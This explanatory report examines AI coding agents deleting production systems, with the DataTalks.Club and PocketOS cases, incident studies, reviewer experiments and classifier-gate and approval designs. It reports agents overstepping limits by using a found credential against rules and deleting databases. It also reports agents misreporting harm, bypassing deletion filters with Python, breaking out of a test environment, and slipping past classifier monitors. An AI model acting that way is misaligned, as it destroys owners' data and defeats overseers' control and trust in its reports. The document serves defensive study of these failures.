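| Control | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Plan gate | Probably stops the first apply. Stops `destroy` if Grigorev reads the list, or if a policy check limits deletions. | No effect, because the agent calls Railway directly. |
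| Scoped credential | Saves production if the agent can delete only the new website's resources. | Saves production if every token the agent can find is limited to staging or to domains. |
| Short-lived credential | Probably no effect, because the agent is using its access at the time. | Saves production if the token expires before the agent finds it. |
| Alert on an immediate deletion | Too late. Grigorev notices quickly anyway. | Too late. Crane notices within ten minutes. |
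| Alert with delayed deletion | Grigorev cancels the deletion. | Crane cancels the deletion. |

Plan approval would most clearly have helped with the first apply at DataTalks.Club, because Grigorev did notice that 100 resources was far too many and needed only a pause before the agent went ahead. It's harder to say what he would have done with the second plan. It would have named the production database, but he was sure he was deleting duplicates and may not have read a long list. A policy check that rejects any plan with more than one deletion would have stopped the command whether or not he read the list.

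Scoping the agent's credential at DataTalks.Club would have taken some effort, because the new website was supposed to share the course platform's network and the agent therefore needed some access to production resources. But the agent did not need to delete the database, and explicitly denying that one operation would have saved the students' work. Grigorev had told the agent to leave production alone, but that instruction could not block the deletion.

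At PocketOS, every token the agent could find needed to be limited, including the one it found in an unrelated file. Giving the agent a narrow credential for its staging task wouldn't have been enough, because it looked for another credential when its existing ones failed.

A short token lifetime might also have helped at PocketOS, because the agent found the token in a file instead of receiving it for the task. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) confirms that the token was long-lived. If it had expired after the domain work, the agent could not have used it. A short lifetime would not have helped if someone had been changing domains that afternoon, because the token would still have been valid.

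A permission prompt in Cursor might have shown Crane the deletion request before the agent sent it, but he doesn't say whether prompts were on. He says that Cursor's standing instructions and his own project rules both told the agent not to take destructive steps without a request. He also recalls a bug in the Cursor mode that is supposed to limit an agent to reading until the user approves its plan, which a Cursor employee acknowledged in December 2025. In that incident, the user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction before running more commands. An approval step inside the agent's own software can fail in this way, whereas Railway could have required confirmation from every caller.

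Delayed deletion is the only measure in the table that would have helped in both cases even after the agent had made its mistake. Railway's 48-hour rule now covers requests like the one at PocketOS. AWS's hidden copy served a similar purpose for Grigorev, but he didn't know about it in advance and had to wait a day to use it.

### Outages at AWS

According to *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a press article linked at least two AWS outages in 2025 to Amazon's coding agents, Kiro and Amazon Q Developer. In one of them, an agent reportedly chose to delete and recreate part of a production environment while troubleshooting, and the systems that analyse customers' costs were down for about 13 hours.

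This second-hand summary leaves out the facts needed to judge the three controls. Halamish and Tokarev don't say what access Amazon had given the agent, or whether a person approved the change. If the agent had a credential that was much too broad, the access settings may explain the outage better than the agent's choice.

Agents have also damaged systems outside the company that runs them. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test broke out of their isolated environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

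### A study of 290 reports

Larger collections can show whether the problems at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS are common among reported incidents. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 205 come from GitHub, where users report software faults. The rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws.

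The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its work. They found confirmed harm in 158 reports. Another 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness with no demonstrated effect.

In the first two groups, agents most often overwrote files (44%) or deleted them (39%), and the remaining cases were leaks of secrets. Where the reports mention recovery, 40% of the harm was permanent. Grigorev and Crane were luckier because their providers had copies they didn't know about, but someone whose agent wipes a laptop has no provider to ask for a copy.

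Each report could have several causes. The model was a cause in 168 reports, for example because it pursued the wrong goal or deleted more than the user wanted. The software that runs the agent's commands was a cause in 218. In 77 reports, that software restricted the agent's built-in tools but not its shell commands, so an agent that couldn't delete a file with the built-in tool could still delete it from the shell. Similarly, AWS warns that a rule on its MCP server doesn't cover a developer's own credentials.

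Another 52 reports involve filters that check a command's text rather than its effect. A filter that blocks the usual deletion command, `rm`, still lets an agent delete the same file with a line of Python. Grigorev told Rootly that he had seen a Twitter post about an agent doing this after a filter blocked its first attempt.

User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of them, nobody reviewed the action because the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the user saw a prompt but couldn't tell from it what would happen. A few reports belong to both groups. In one case, the agent asked for permission to run `python3 setup.py`, which is an ordinary way to install software, but approving it allowed the agent to run whatever code was in the file.

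Zhong and colleagues think the two are connected, because users who face hundreds of uninformative prompts in a session stop reading them or turn them off. Their reports fit this explanation but can't confirm it, since few people write down why they changed a setting. The findings also support the researchers' own design, a file system that lets the agent work on provisional changes and then shows the user what actually changed.

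The point about uninformative prompts applies least to Terraform, because a Terraform plan lists the resources that will be deleted, which is the kind of information these users lacked. The point about automatic approval applies fully, as the first `terraform apply` at DataTalks.Club illustrates.

None of these numbers is a share of all accidents. They don't show that poor review contributes to 36% of accidents (105 of 290), because 132 of the reports contain no confirmed accident. Leaving out destructive actions that users had asked for also removes some cases in which the person was most at fault. The reports concern files on users' own machines, while a plan gate or an AWS role protects cloud resources.

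### Cyera's collection

Halamish and Tokarev's study covers more kinds of damage and is closer to business systems. They work for Cyera, which sells data security products and was preparing to launch one for AI agents two months after the study. The company therefore benefits if customers think the problem is large.

Researchers collected 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, including entries from incident databases, security news and community forums. They sorted the records with Claude Opus 4.7 and reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases of agents causing harm relevant to businesses, 188 of which involved no outside attacker.

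The largest category, "real-world damage", contains 137 incidents. In 65 of them, an agent deleted something, such as a database, files, code history or cloud resources. Fewer than 65 therefore involve infrastructure. The category also includes runaway bills, falsified results and robotaxis that stopped in the road.

The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, for a total of 218, which matches neither 344 nor 188. Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. Perhaps some incidents belong to more than one category, or the categories include some attacks. Nobody outside the company can check until it publishes the list.

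PocketOS is one case that others can check. Leib reported that both Crane and Railway considered the data restored. A month later, on 28 May, Halamish and Tokarev wrote, citing a newspaper, that the company had permanently lost some recent data.

Incident databases can also contain errors or rely on few sources. The OECD's AI incident monitor has an entry titled *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, whose AI-generated summary reports "significant data loss". The entry also lists real estate as an affected industry, although PocketOS mostly serves car rental companies. The AI Incident Database's entry on DataTalks.Club, *Incident 1424*, relies on two sources, Grigorev's own post and a news article. Several entries about one incident may therefore all depend on what one person wrote on the day it happened.

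The two studies probably overlap too, since both include reports about Claude Code from GitHub. Adding 290 and 188 would count some incidents twice.

### Rates and averted accidents

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp increase from December, which they attribute to companies adopting coding agents. That is plausible, but it means the increase can't show whether agents became more dangerous. If ten times as many teams use agents, the number of accidents can rise even if each agent is safer than before. Publicity can also encourage people to report accidents they would once have kept to themselves.

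The same problem arises when people judge a control by counting the reports in which it was missing. In an invented example, 1,000 teams turn off permission prompts and 10 of them lose a database, while 100 teams leave the prompts on and 1 of them loses a database. The accident rate is 1% in both groups, so the prompts made no difference, even though they were off in 10 of the 11 accidents. Calculating the real rates would require knowing how many teams use each setting and how much work their agents do.

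Incident reports can make effective controls look bad. If a reviewer rejects 99 dangerous plans and approves the hundredth, only the hundredth becomes an incident, and readers see only the failed review. Grigorev's interrupted apply is a rare published example of a person catching a mistake partway, and he probably wrote about it only because the agent deleted his database an hour later.

Halamish and Tokarev say that many organisations are reluctant to disclose exposed secrets or poor access control, and that some never notice them. If so, there are more incidents than reports, but this doesn't let us estimate how many more.

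Attention is uneven even among public reports. A Railway customer lost a volume 11 days before PocketOS did, asked for help in *Postgress volume lost*, and received one reply. Crane's post about the PocketOS loss had more than 6.8 million views by the end of the month, according to Leib. A reader who relied on the news would have known about the PocketOS loss but not the earlier one.

### An agent's explanation of its mistake

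After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain its action. The agent wrote, "I violated every principle I was given," and said it had guessed instead of checking. Crane presents this as a confession and as evidence of what went wrong, and many news reports repeated it.

A language model writes its answer to such a question after the event, based on the conversation so far, which here included the rules, the deletion and an upset user. It could produce a convincing apology from these whether or not the apology describes how it chose the command. The agent may have "guessed" that the volume belonged only to staging, but its statement can't establish that.

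Where Zhong and colleagues' reports describe the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, made false claims about its work in another 11%, and recognised the harm and apologised in 21%. In one report, an agent erased a file and immediately claimed that there had been no problems. An investigator who asked these agents what had happened would often have received a wrong answer.

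Parts of the agent's statement can be checked. Crane says the rules the agent quoted match Cursor's published instructions and his own project rules, and a record of its commands would show whether it read Railway's documentation first. Railway has confirmed the facts that matter most for preventing another deletion, such as what the token allowed, so those don't depend on the agent's statement.

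## Experiments with human reviewers

Incident reports rarely mention the mistakes that reviewers catch, so measuring how often they do takes an experiment with planted mistakes.

### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic ran such an experiment on Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares human reviewers with auto mode, the company's name for its classifier gate. The experiment had these steps:

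1. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, so their own projects were never at risk. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured.
2. The testers answered Claude Code's permission prompts as they worked.
3. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt.
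4. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.
5. Anthropic checked whether the classifier would have blocked the same commands.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

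| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and these reviewers would have blocked 943 dangerous commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the classifier alone.

The testers also blocked only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with about 15% of those it caught. If they had blocked both kinds equally often, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 missed commands, not 6. Perhaps the commands that a classifier misses also look harmless to people. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and if the 116 misses were mostly repeats of two or three commands, the pattern may not hold for others.

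A second reviewer is useful if they notice things the first does not. At the shop, a colleague might know that another team uses orders-staging for a monthly report, which no program could tell from the command. The testers had no such knowledge because they had no colleagues or systems of their own in the test environment.

### Approval fatigue

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they answer more of them. Zhong and colleagues suspected that it also caused many of the incidents in their reports, but couldn't measure it.

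Another possible explanation is that the people who reached their 50th prompt were careless from the start, since someone who approves everything without reading gets through prompts quickly. How much this matters depends on how Anthropic chose when to present the dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't explain this or say how many testers were in each group.

Fatigue doesn't explain most of the failures, even if it explains the whole decline. Early in the session, before the testers had answered dozens of prompts, they approved about five out of six dangerous commands. A team that cut its prompts to a handful per session might therefore go from stopping 1 in 20 dangerous commands to stopping 1 in 6, which is a big improvement but would still be a poor way to protect orders-prod.

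### How much the result depends on the test

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default. It gives no examples of the planted commands, so outsiders can't judge whether they happened to suit the classifier. With 1,053 testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points, so the doubts are about the test's design. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for a moderate bias to reverse.

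A bigger omission is that Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in this experiment. A gate that blocked every command would have scored 100% but been unusable.

The test conditions may have made people look worse or better at reviewing than they are. The testers had less at stake than an engineer at work, but they knew they were being watched, and the planted command was clearly dangerous. A real mistake by an agent can be much harder to spot. If the engineer has asked for a deletion, the only warning may be the word "prod" where "staging" should be.

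The testers' experience is also unclear. The announcement describes them as professional testers in its text but as "paid developers" in a chart caption, which Willison (2026) quotes in his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Willison, a software developer, finds it easy to believe that constant approval requests don't keep people safe. He also points out that the classifier missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the announcement's separate claim that auto mode defeats prompt injection.

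The 89% figure also doesn't cover what happens after a block. According to Anthropic, Claude then usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user for permission. When it asks, the decision goes back to a person, and the experiment didn't measure how people answer.

### What the approval screen shows

Some users in Zhong and colleagues' reports did see a prompt but couldn't tell from it what would happen. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more informative screen leads to better decisions.

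In one example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows the problem. To notice it, the reviewer has to know what the user asked for and how the agent made the file.

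The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens:

- The conventional screen gave a short description of the action.
- The detailed screen added the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient.
- The log screen also showed the user's original instructions and a full list of the agent's earlier steps in order of time.
- The consequence screen contained the same facts as the log screen, but linked the relevant steps and summed up their combined effect in one statement above the buttons. It didn't say whether the action broke the user's rules.

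Each volunteer judged 12 requests, of which 6 were unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests involved email, calendars, cloud documents and purchasing. Each screen therefore received 120 decisions on unsafe requests and 120 on legitimate ones:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
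| Detailed | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Log | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

Volunteers who saw more information approved fewer dangerous actions. Between the conventional screen and the consequence screen, unsafe approvals fell by 37 while legitimate approvals fell by only 7, so the volunteers were not simply refusing everything.

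The consequence screen's advantage over the log is less certain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. But the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so there may be no benefit. They don't give an interval for the larger drop between the conventional screen and the log. With 20 people per screen, a few unusually careful volunteers could have influenced that drop too. They also didn't register their analysis in advance, and they call it exploratory.

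Even with the best screen, volunteers approved about one in four unsafe requests. When the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, they approved 7 of 30 requests whether they saw the log or the consequence screen. One sentence about the outcome may be too short to explain how the agent reached it.

The consequence screen also takes longer to read. Fifty decisions would take about 28 minutes at its median speed, compared with about 14 at the conventional screen's. A team could hardly ask reviewers for that extra time on every command, but it could for a few important changes a day.

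The volunteers with the conventional screen refused 45% of unsafe requests, against 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The figures aren't directly comparable because the two studies used different people and tasks. The frequency of unsafe requests probably matters a lot too, because people who keep finding problems have a reason to keep looking. Half of the volunteers' requests were unsafe, while Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a whole session. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when unsafe requests are rare, as they usually are at work.

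Their screen also suggests a simple addition to the shop's plan gate. A Terraform plan doesn't show what the engineer asked for, so the pipeline could print the original request, "Remove orders-staging", directly above the list of deletions. The reviewer then wouldn't have to remember the request or rely on the agent's summary.

### Rules that people write in advance

If people judge individual requests badly, they might do better by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this in August with 113 people without a software background.

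Each participant supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of which the user's tasks required. The other 7 went further than the user had asked, for example by buying an airport lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old work timesheet. These 7 resemble the overeager actions in Anthropic's incident log, although none involved a production system.

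One group approved or denied every action. In another, a model allowed 8 actions automatically and passed the remaining 10, including all 7 unrequested ones, to the person. Before the day began, the last group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Person decides everything | Model decides some | Own rules |
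|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approvals when asked about an unrequested action | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Approvals when asked about deleting the timesheet | 12 of 34 | 16 of 44 | 17 of 29 |

The people with their own rules were the least protected. Their adjusted rate of blocking unrequested actions was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided everything (95% interval 8 to 32 points). The adjusted gap with the group that had the model was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

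When the assistant asked for approval, people mostly said yes. In this group 148 unrequested actions went ahead, and people had individually approved 133 of them. Careless "allow" rules weren't the main reason these actions went ahead. Of the 140 rules, only 10 were "allow", 16 were "never" and 114 were "ask", which only postpones the decision.

For private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked every unrequested action without interfering with any of the tasks, which they couldn't have known in advance. For deletions, 29 chose "ask". Some participants also contradicted what they had said before the simulated day about how the assistant should handle certain example actions. In 56 cases, someone had answered "never" for an action but then wrote an "ask" rule that covered it, and in 24 of those cases they approved the action when the prompt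 appeared.

The study doesn't show why people with their own rules approved so much. They saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had marked "ask", so the groups' approval rates aren't directly comparable. The most cautious people may have written "never" and received no prompts. This can't be the whole explanation, because the group blocked less even when automatic blocks are counted.

Yan also added people to this group after the original random assignment. Among the 94 originally assigned participants, the gap from the group that decided everything was 25 points, but only 16 of them had written rules. The sessions averaged about 11 minutes and involved no real money or data. A professional who writes permission rules for a company may well choose differently.

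All three groups felt similarly in control, so a team shouldn't take its engineers' confidence as evidence that their approvals work.

In the group with the model, people approved 46% of the 7 unrequested actions even though the model had flagged them all. Blocking every flagged action would have stopped all 7, but also 3 actions the user needed. The shop's policy check is similarly strict and rejects a plan before any reviewer can approve it.

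Experienced developers can also ignore a warning. *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?*, a summary in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, reports that most developers in a Northeastern University experiment missed malicious code written by their agent and that some accepted it even after a correct warning.

### Reading infrastructure code

No published experiment seems to have given people infrastructure plans or code with planted faults and counted how many they found. The closest work tests whether people understand infrastructure code.

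In *On the Understandability of Design-Level Security Practices in Infrastructure-as-Code Scripts*, Ntentos, Lueger and colleagues (2024) asked 94 university students questions about two small systems, such as which servers send their logs to Amazon's monitoring service. One system used Terraform and the other Ansible, a tool that configures servers. Each student had the code for both systems and, for one of them, also had diagrams and measurements of how well it followed certain security practices.

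On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the Terraform system was 0.45 with the code alone and 0.61 with the extra material. For the Ansible system, it rose from 0.29 to 0.40. The students didn't take significantly longer with the extra material.

Participants took about half an hour on each system, far longer than a permission prompt usually gets, and the researchers had chosen small systems to avoid tiring them. With only the code, they still got fewer than half of the answers right. Some had never used infrastructure as code before, so a team's regular reviewers would probably do better. But the result supports showing reviewers the computed plan as well as the edited files, since a person who struggles to tell from code which servers send logs may also struggle to tell what an edit will delete. *On the understandability of coupling-related practices in infrastructure-as-code based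 deployments* describes a second experiment that also compares code with diagrams and measurements, using questions about how closely a system's parts depend on each other.

### Why plan review could be better or worse than prompts

A Terraform plan gives the reviewer more information than a typical prompt, and Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that this helps. A plan also covers a whole change, so the reviewer might make one decision instead of 50. A colleague who reviews the plan also isn't in the middle of the task and impatient to continue.

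Anthropic reports that, in ordinary use, people reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its permission prompts. People therefore seem to take plans more seriously, but the figures don't show that they find the dangerous ones. These are task plans, and people may reject a safe one because they want the work done differently.

Other features of plans could make reviewers perform worse. A prompt contains one command, while a plan may list dozens of changes, so a replacement of orders-prod could appear among 20 harmless label changes. A colleague reviewing a plan may also not know what the engineer wanted. In a busy team, plans can become as routine as prompts, and nearly all of them will be fine.

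A team can't assume that someone who is careful with one kind of review is careful with another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code still often approved some type of action without a close look.

Reviewers can also receive more than a plan. For changes to networks and other systems, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) describes a bundle containing the proposed change, the conditions that must hold first, the checks completed, a schedule for applying the change in stages, the signs that should trigger a reversal, and links to the evidence. The paper adds that the bundle doesn't guarantee a good decision.

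Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This is reasonable, since the classifier misses some dangerous commands and an engineer may have information about production that the classifier lacks. But the company's own experiment gives little reason to think a glance at a prompt would be enough.

Plan review wouldn't be hard to test directly. A company could insert one faulty plan into the normal queue of each of 100 engineers who review Terraform changes at work, with the apply step disabled for that plan. The fault might be a wrong state file, a replaced database or a firewall rule that admits too many addresses. The company would count how many engineers stopped the faulty plan and how many harmless plans they rejected. With 100 engineers, the catch rate would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points, enough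 to distinguish 14% from 50%. If half of the engineers also saw the original request above the plan, the test could show whether that helps, but only if the catch rate changed by around 20 points or more.

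## Tests of gates run by software

In Anthropic's experiment, people approved dangerous commands more often as a session went on, while the classifier's results stayed the same. A team that wants to depend less on tired reviewers has three options. It can instruct the agent to ask before doing anything dangerous, which leaves the decision with the agent. It can use a classifier gate, which gives the decision to another model. Or it can write fixed rules and have a program outside the agent enforce them.

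### What agents do without a gate

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents go wrong when nothing checks their actions. The researchers built 69 operations tasks, such as rolling back a staging release or deleting a temporary tag. Each task had one correct action, and the researchers worded each request in 32 ways, from exact to very vague. The agents worked in isolated test environments with no approval step, and a program compared each environment before and after to see what had changed.

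The agents often stopped without acting. They changed the wrong thing or did more than the task needed in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where they acted, depending on the agent and the model. That is 27% to 46% of all runs.

How precisely the request identified the target mattered most. When the request identified it exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were correct and went no further than necessary. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one", the share fell to 8.6%. The agents tended to pick a plausible candidate instead of asking. An engineer who writes "remove orders-staging" instead of "remove the old database" should therefore prevent many mistakes with very little effort.

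Raising the stakes barely changed how often the agents acted. Half of the wordings placed the action on a shared or production system, where a mistake would affect others and nobody could undo it. The agents acted in 64.0% of those runs, compared with 65.5% when the possible damage was contained. A team can't assume that an agent will be more careful with a production database.

Ji and colleagues made most of the requests vague on purpose, so these rates don't show how often accidents happen in ordinary work. They also tested mostly small models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger models may ask more often.

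### Telling the agent to ask first

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports a September test in which three language models were told to seek approval before any dangerous operation. They still permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations presented to them.

The 78.1% figure counts a model's request for confirmation as permission, on the assumption that an unsupervised agent would answer its own request. If an engineer had been there to answer, some of those requests would have been the correct way to follow the instruction. The figure therefore applies best to agents that run unsupervised.

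The models were also inconsistent. Each judged every case five times at temperature zero, and its answers agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model. One successful trial of an instruction is therefore weak evidence that it will work the next time.

Many teams put such instructions in a file that the agent reads when it starts work, as Crane did at PocketOS. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested a 278-word rules file on coding agents in October. Three of the agents faced situations that tempted them to overstep. In one situation, the agent had an expired credential but could also use a much broader token and a destructive shortcut, similar to what the PocketOS agent found. The services were mock-ups, and in most runs a simple filter that used no model was set up to block forbidden requests before they reached the services.

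In 90 runs behind the filter, agents attempted 5 forbidden requests, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it, and the filter blocked them all. In 45 runs with no filter and a neutral file in place of the rules, 7 forbidden requests reached the mock service.

Because of an error in Dhuri's script, the filter was always on when the agents had the rules file. The study therefore can't show whether the file alone would have prevented anything, and the difference between 3 attempts and 2 is too small to mean much. The one hint that the file had an effect comes from a test in which an agent used a token it had found. It did so in all 5 runs without the file, but tried to in only one of 5 runs with it, and the filter blocked that attempt.

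The file also lowered the score of one agent, OpenAI's Codex CLI, on ordinary programming tasks from 99.0% to 67.7%, because the agent followed a general rule in the file and added something the task didn't require. The other three agents' scores barely changed.

### How Anthropic's classifier works

Auto mode, Claude Code's classifier gate, doesn't review everything. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in its project folder without a check. The classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands and calls to outside services, in two stages:

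1. A fast filter answers yes or no to whether it should block the action, without reasoning first. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
2. If the filter flags the action, the model considers the same information again and reasons step by step before it decides.

Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower and more expensive reasoning is needed only for the few that don't.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's calls. It doesn't receive the agent's reasoning or explanations, because an agent can write a persuasive justification for a bad action, such as a claim that the user had implied consent. Anthropic also withholds the results of those calls, since hidden instructions from an attacker usually arrive in them. A separate program scans the results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

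Suppose the shop's engineer writes "Remove orders-staging" and the agent sends a command to delete orders-prod. The classifier compares the two names, and nothing the agent has written can lead it to discount the difference.

But if the engineer asks for the removal of "the old test database" and the agent tries to delete orders-staging, a classifier that doesn't receive the results can't distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it guessed. With Terraform, the classifier would receive the command `terraform apply` but not the earlier output that listed 38 deletions, so the shop would still need its policy check on the plan.

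Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. The classifier caught fewer overeager actions when Anthropic added the agent's messages and the results. It missed the fewest when Anthropic removed the user's messages, but it also blocked actions that the user had plainly requested.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks a person how to proceed, or ends the session if nobody is available. When Claude Code relies on Anthropic's servers for the review and they return no decision, it blocks the action, according to Anthropic's current documentation. According to the same documentation, a user who approves a task plan can switch to auto mode in the same step. The user then approves only the description of the work, and the classifier reviews the commands.

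### How often the classifier was wrong

Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary calls from employees' work | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

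The second stage cuts the number of blocked ordinary calls from about 850 to about 40, but it lets more of the dangerous calls through. This trade-off makes sense for a programmer who would otherwise face constant interruptions. It suits orders-prod less well, because needlessly blocking a production deletion delays work by a few minutes, while allowing a dangerous one could wipe out the shop's orders. For those deletions, the shop would probably prefer to rely on the fast filter's decision.

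The 17% corresponds to 9 of 52 actions, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set contains no overeager actions that everyone overlooked. Anthropic also used these actions to tune the fast filter and to compare designs, so the classifier might do worse on a fresh set.

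In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as covering a similar one. At the shop, an engineer might approve the removal of a test server and then write "clean up staging", and the classifier would have to determine whether those words also cover a database. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions to fix the problem, but every change made the results worse overall.

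*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tested the classifier on deliberately ambiguous operations tasks. The classifier missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions overall and 70.3% of those it reviewed. The researchers attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% miss rate to the kind of task and don't think the results contradict each other. The high rate also fits Anthropic's account of its own misses, because consent is hardest to judge when requests are vague.

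The safety company Apollo Research later tested the classifier for Anthropic with synthetic attacks. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved the classifier. In the comparison with 1,053 testers, the classifier missed 11% of commands that were clearly dangerous. A team can't treat any of these numbers as the classifier's overall miss rate, because the rate depends on how clearly the user has said what the agent may do.

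In another outside test, the company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack agents running recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence that auto mode stops prompt injection, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

Since March, Anthropic has given the classifier more information, such as which unsaved code changes exist when a command could discard them. It has also moved the default classifier from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, so the March figures describe an older version. Anthropic still warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

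### Fixed rules that tie an approval to one action

A program that enforces fixed rules doesn't have to guess what "clean up staging" covers if someone has already approved a named action on a named target. He and Yu's KedgeFlow, from October 2026, is built around such approvals. For the shop, it would work like this:

1. The agent proposes an exact action: delete orders-staging, in its present version.
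2. A separate component checks the proposal against the shop's policy. If the proposal passes, the component signs a permission for that action and creates a single-use allowance in a shared record.
3. The agent sends its request and the signed permission to a gateway, which compares them field by field.
4. If they match, the gateway marks the allowance as used, gets a credential from a credential broker, checks that the policy still allows the action, and sends the request to the provider.

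This design deals with three faults that can occur after a perfectly good approval.

An agent may send a request that names a different target from the one it has permission to change. For example, it may have permission to delete orders-staging but send a request that names orders-prod. The gateway detects the difference and refuses the request before using up the allowance. He and Yu tested requests with a changed target, changed settings and an altered permission, and the gateway refused them all.

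Another case is one approval being used twice. Suppose two of the agent's tasks present the same approval at the same moment to two copies of the gateway. If each copy checks that the approval is unused before marking it as used, both tasks can pass the check before either copy marks it. KedgeFlow checks and marks the approval in a single step in the shared record, so it is already marked as used when the second request is checked.

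To test this, He and Yu had 32 requests compete for each of 41 allowances and 128 requests compete for each of another 41. Of the 6,560 requests, exactly 82 succeeded, one for each allowance. The guarantee depends on the record never going back to an earlier version. If the shop restored the record from last night's backup, approvals used since then would work again.

The third fault is a retry after a lost reply. The agent sends the deletion, the connection fails, and the agent can't tell whether the provider received the request. A second attempt is often harmless because the database is already gone, but if a colleague has since created a new orders-staging for the next round of tests, the retry would delete it. KedgeFlow records the outcome of the first attempt as unknown and keeps the allowance marked as used, so a second attempt needs a new approval. In the test, the target made the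 change and then returned an error, and the gateway refused the repeated request.

The drawback is that an approved action may not have happened and still can't be repeated automatically, so someone has to find out what the provider did.

### What the KedgeFlow tests leave open

All these tests ran on one computer against a mock service. The simulated operation took a machine out of service rather than deleting a database, and a script stood in for the hijacked agent. The tests show that the program follows its rules under these conditions, but they don't show how it would behave with AWS, after a crash, or with a real agent looking for another route. They also don't measure how much legitimate work the rules would delay.

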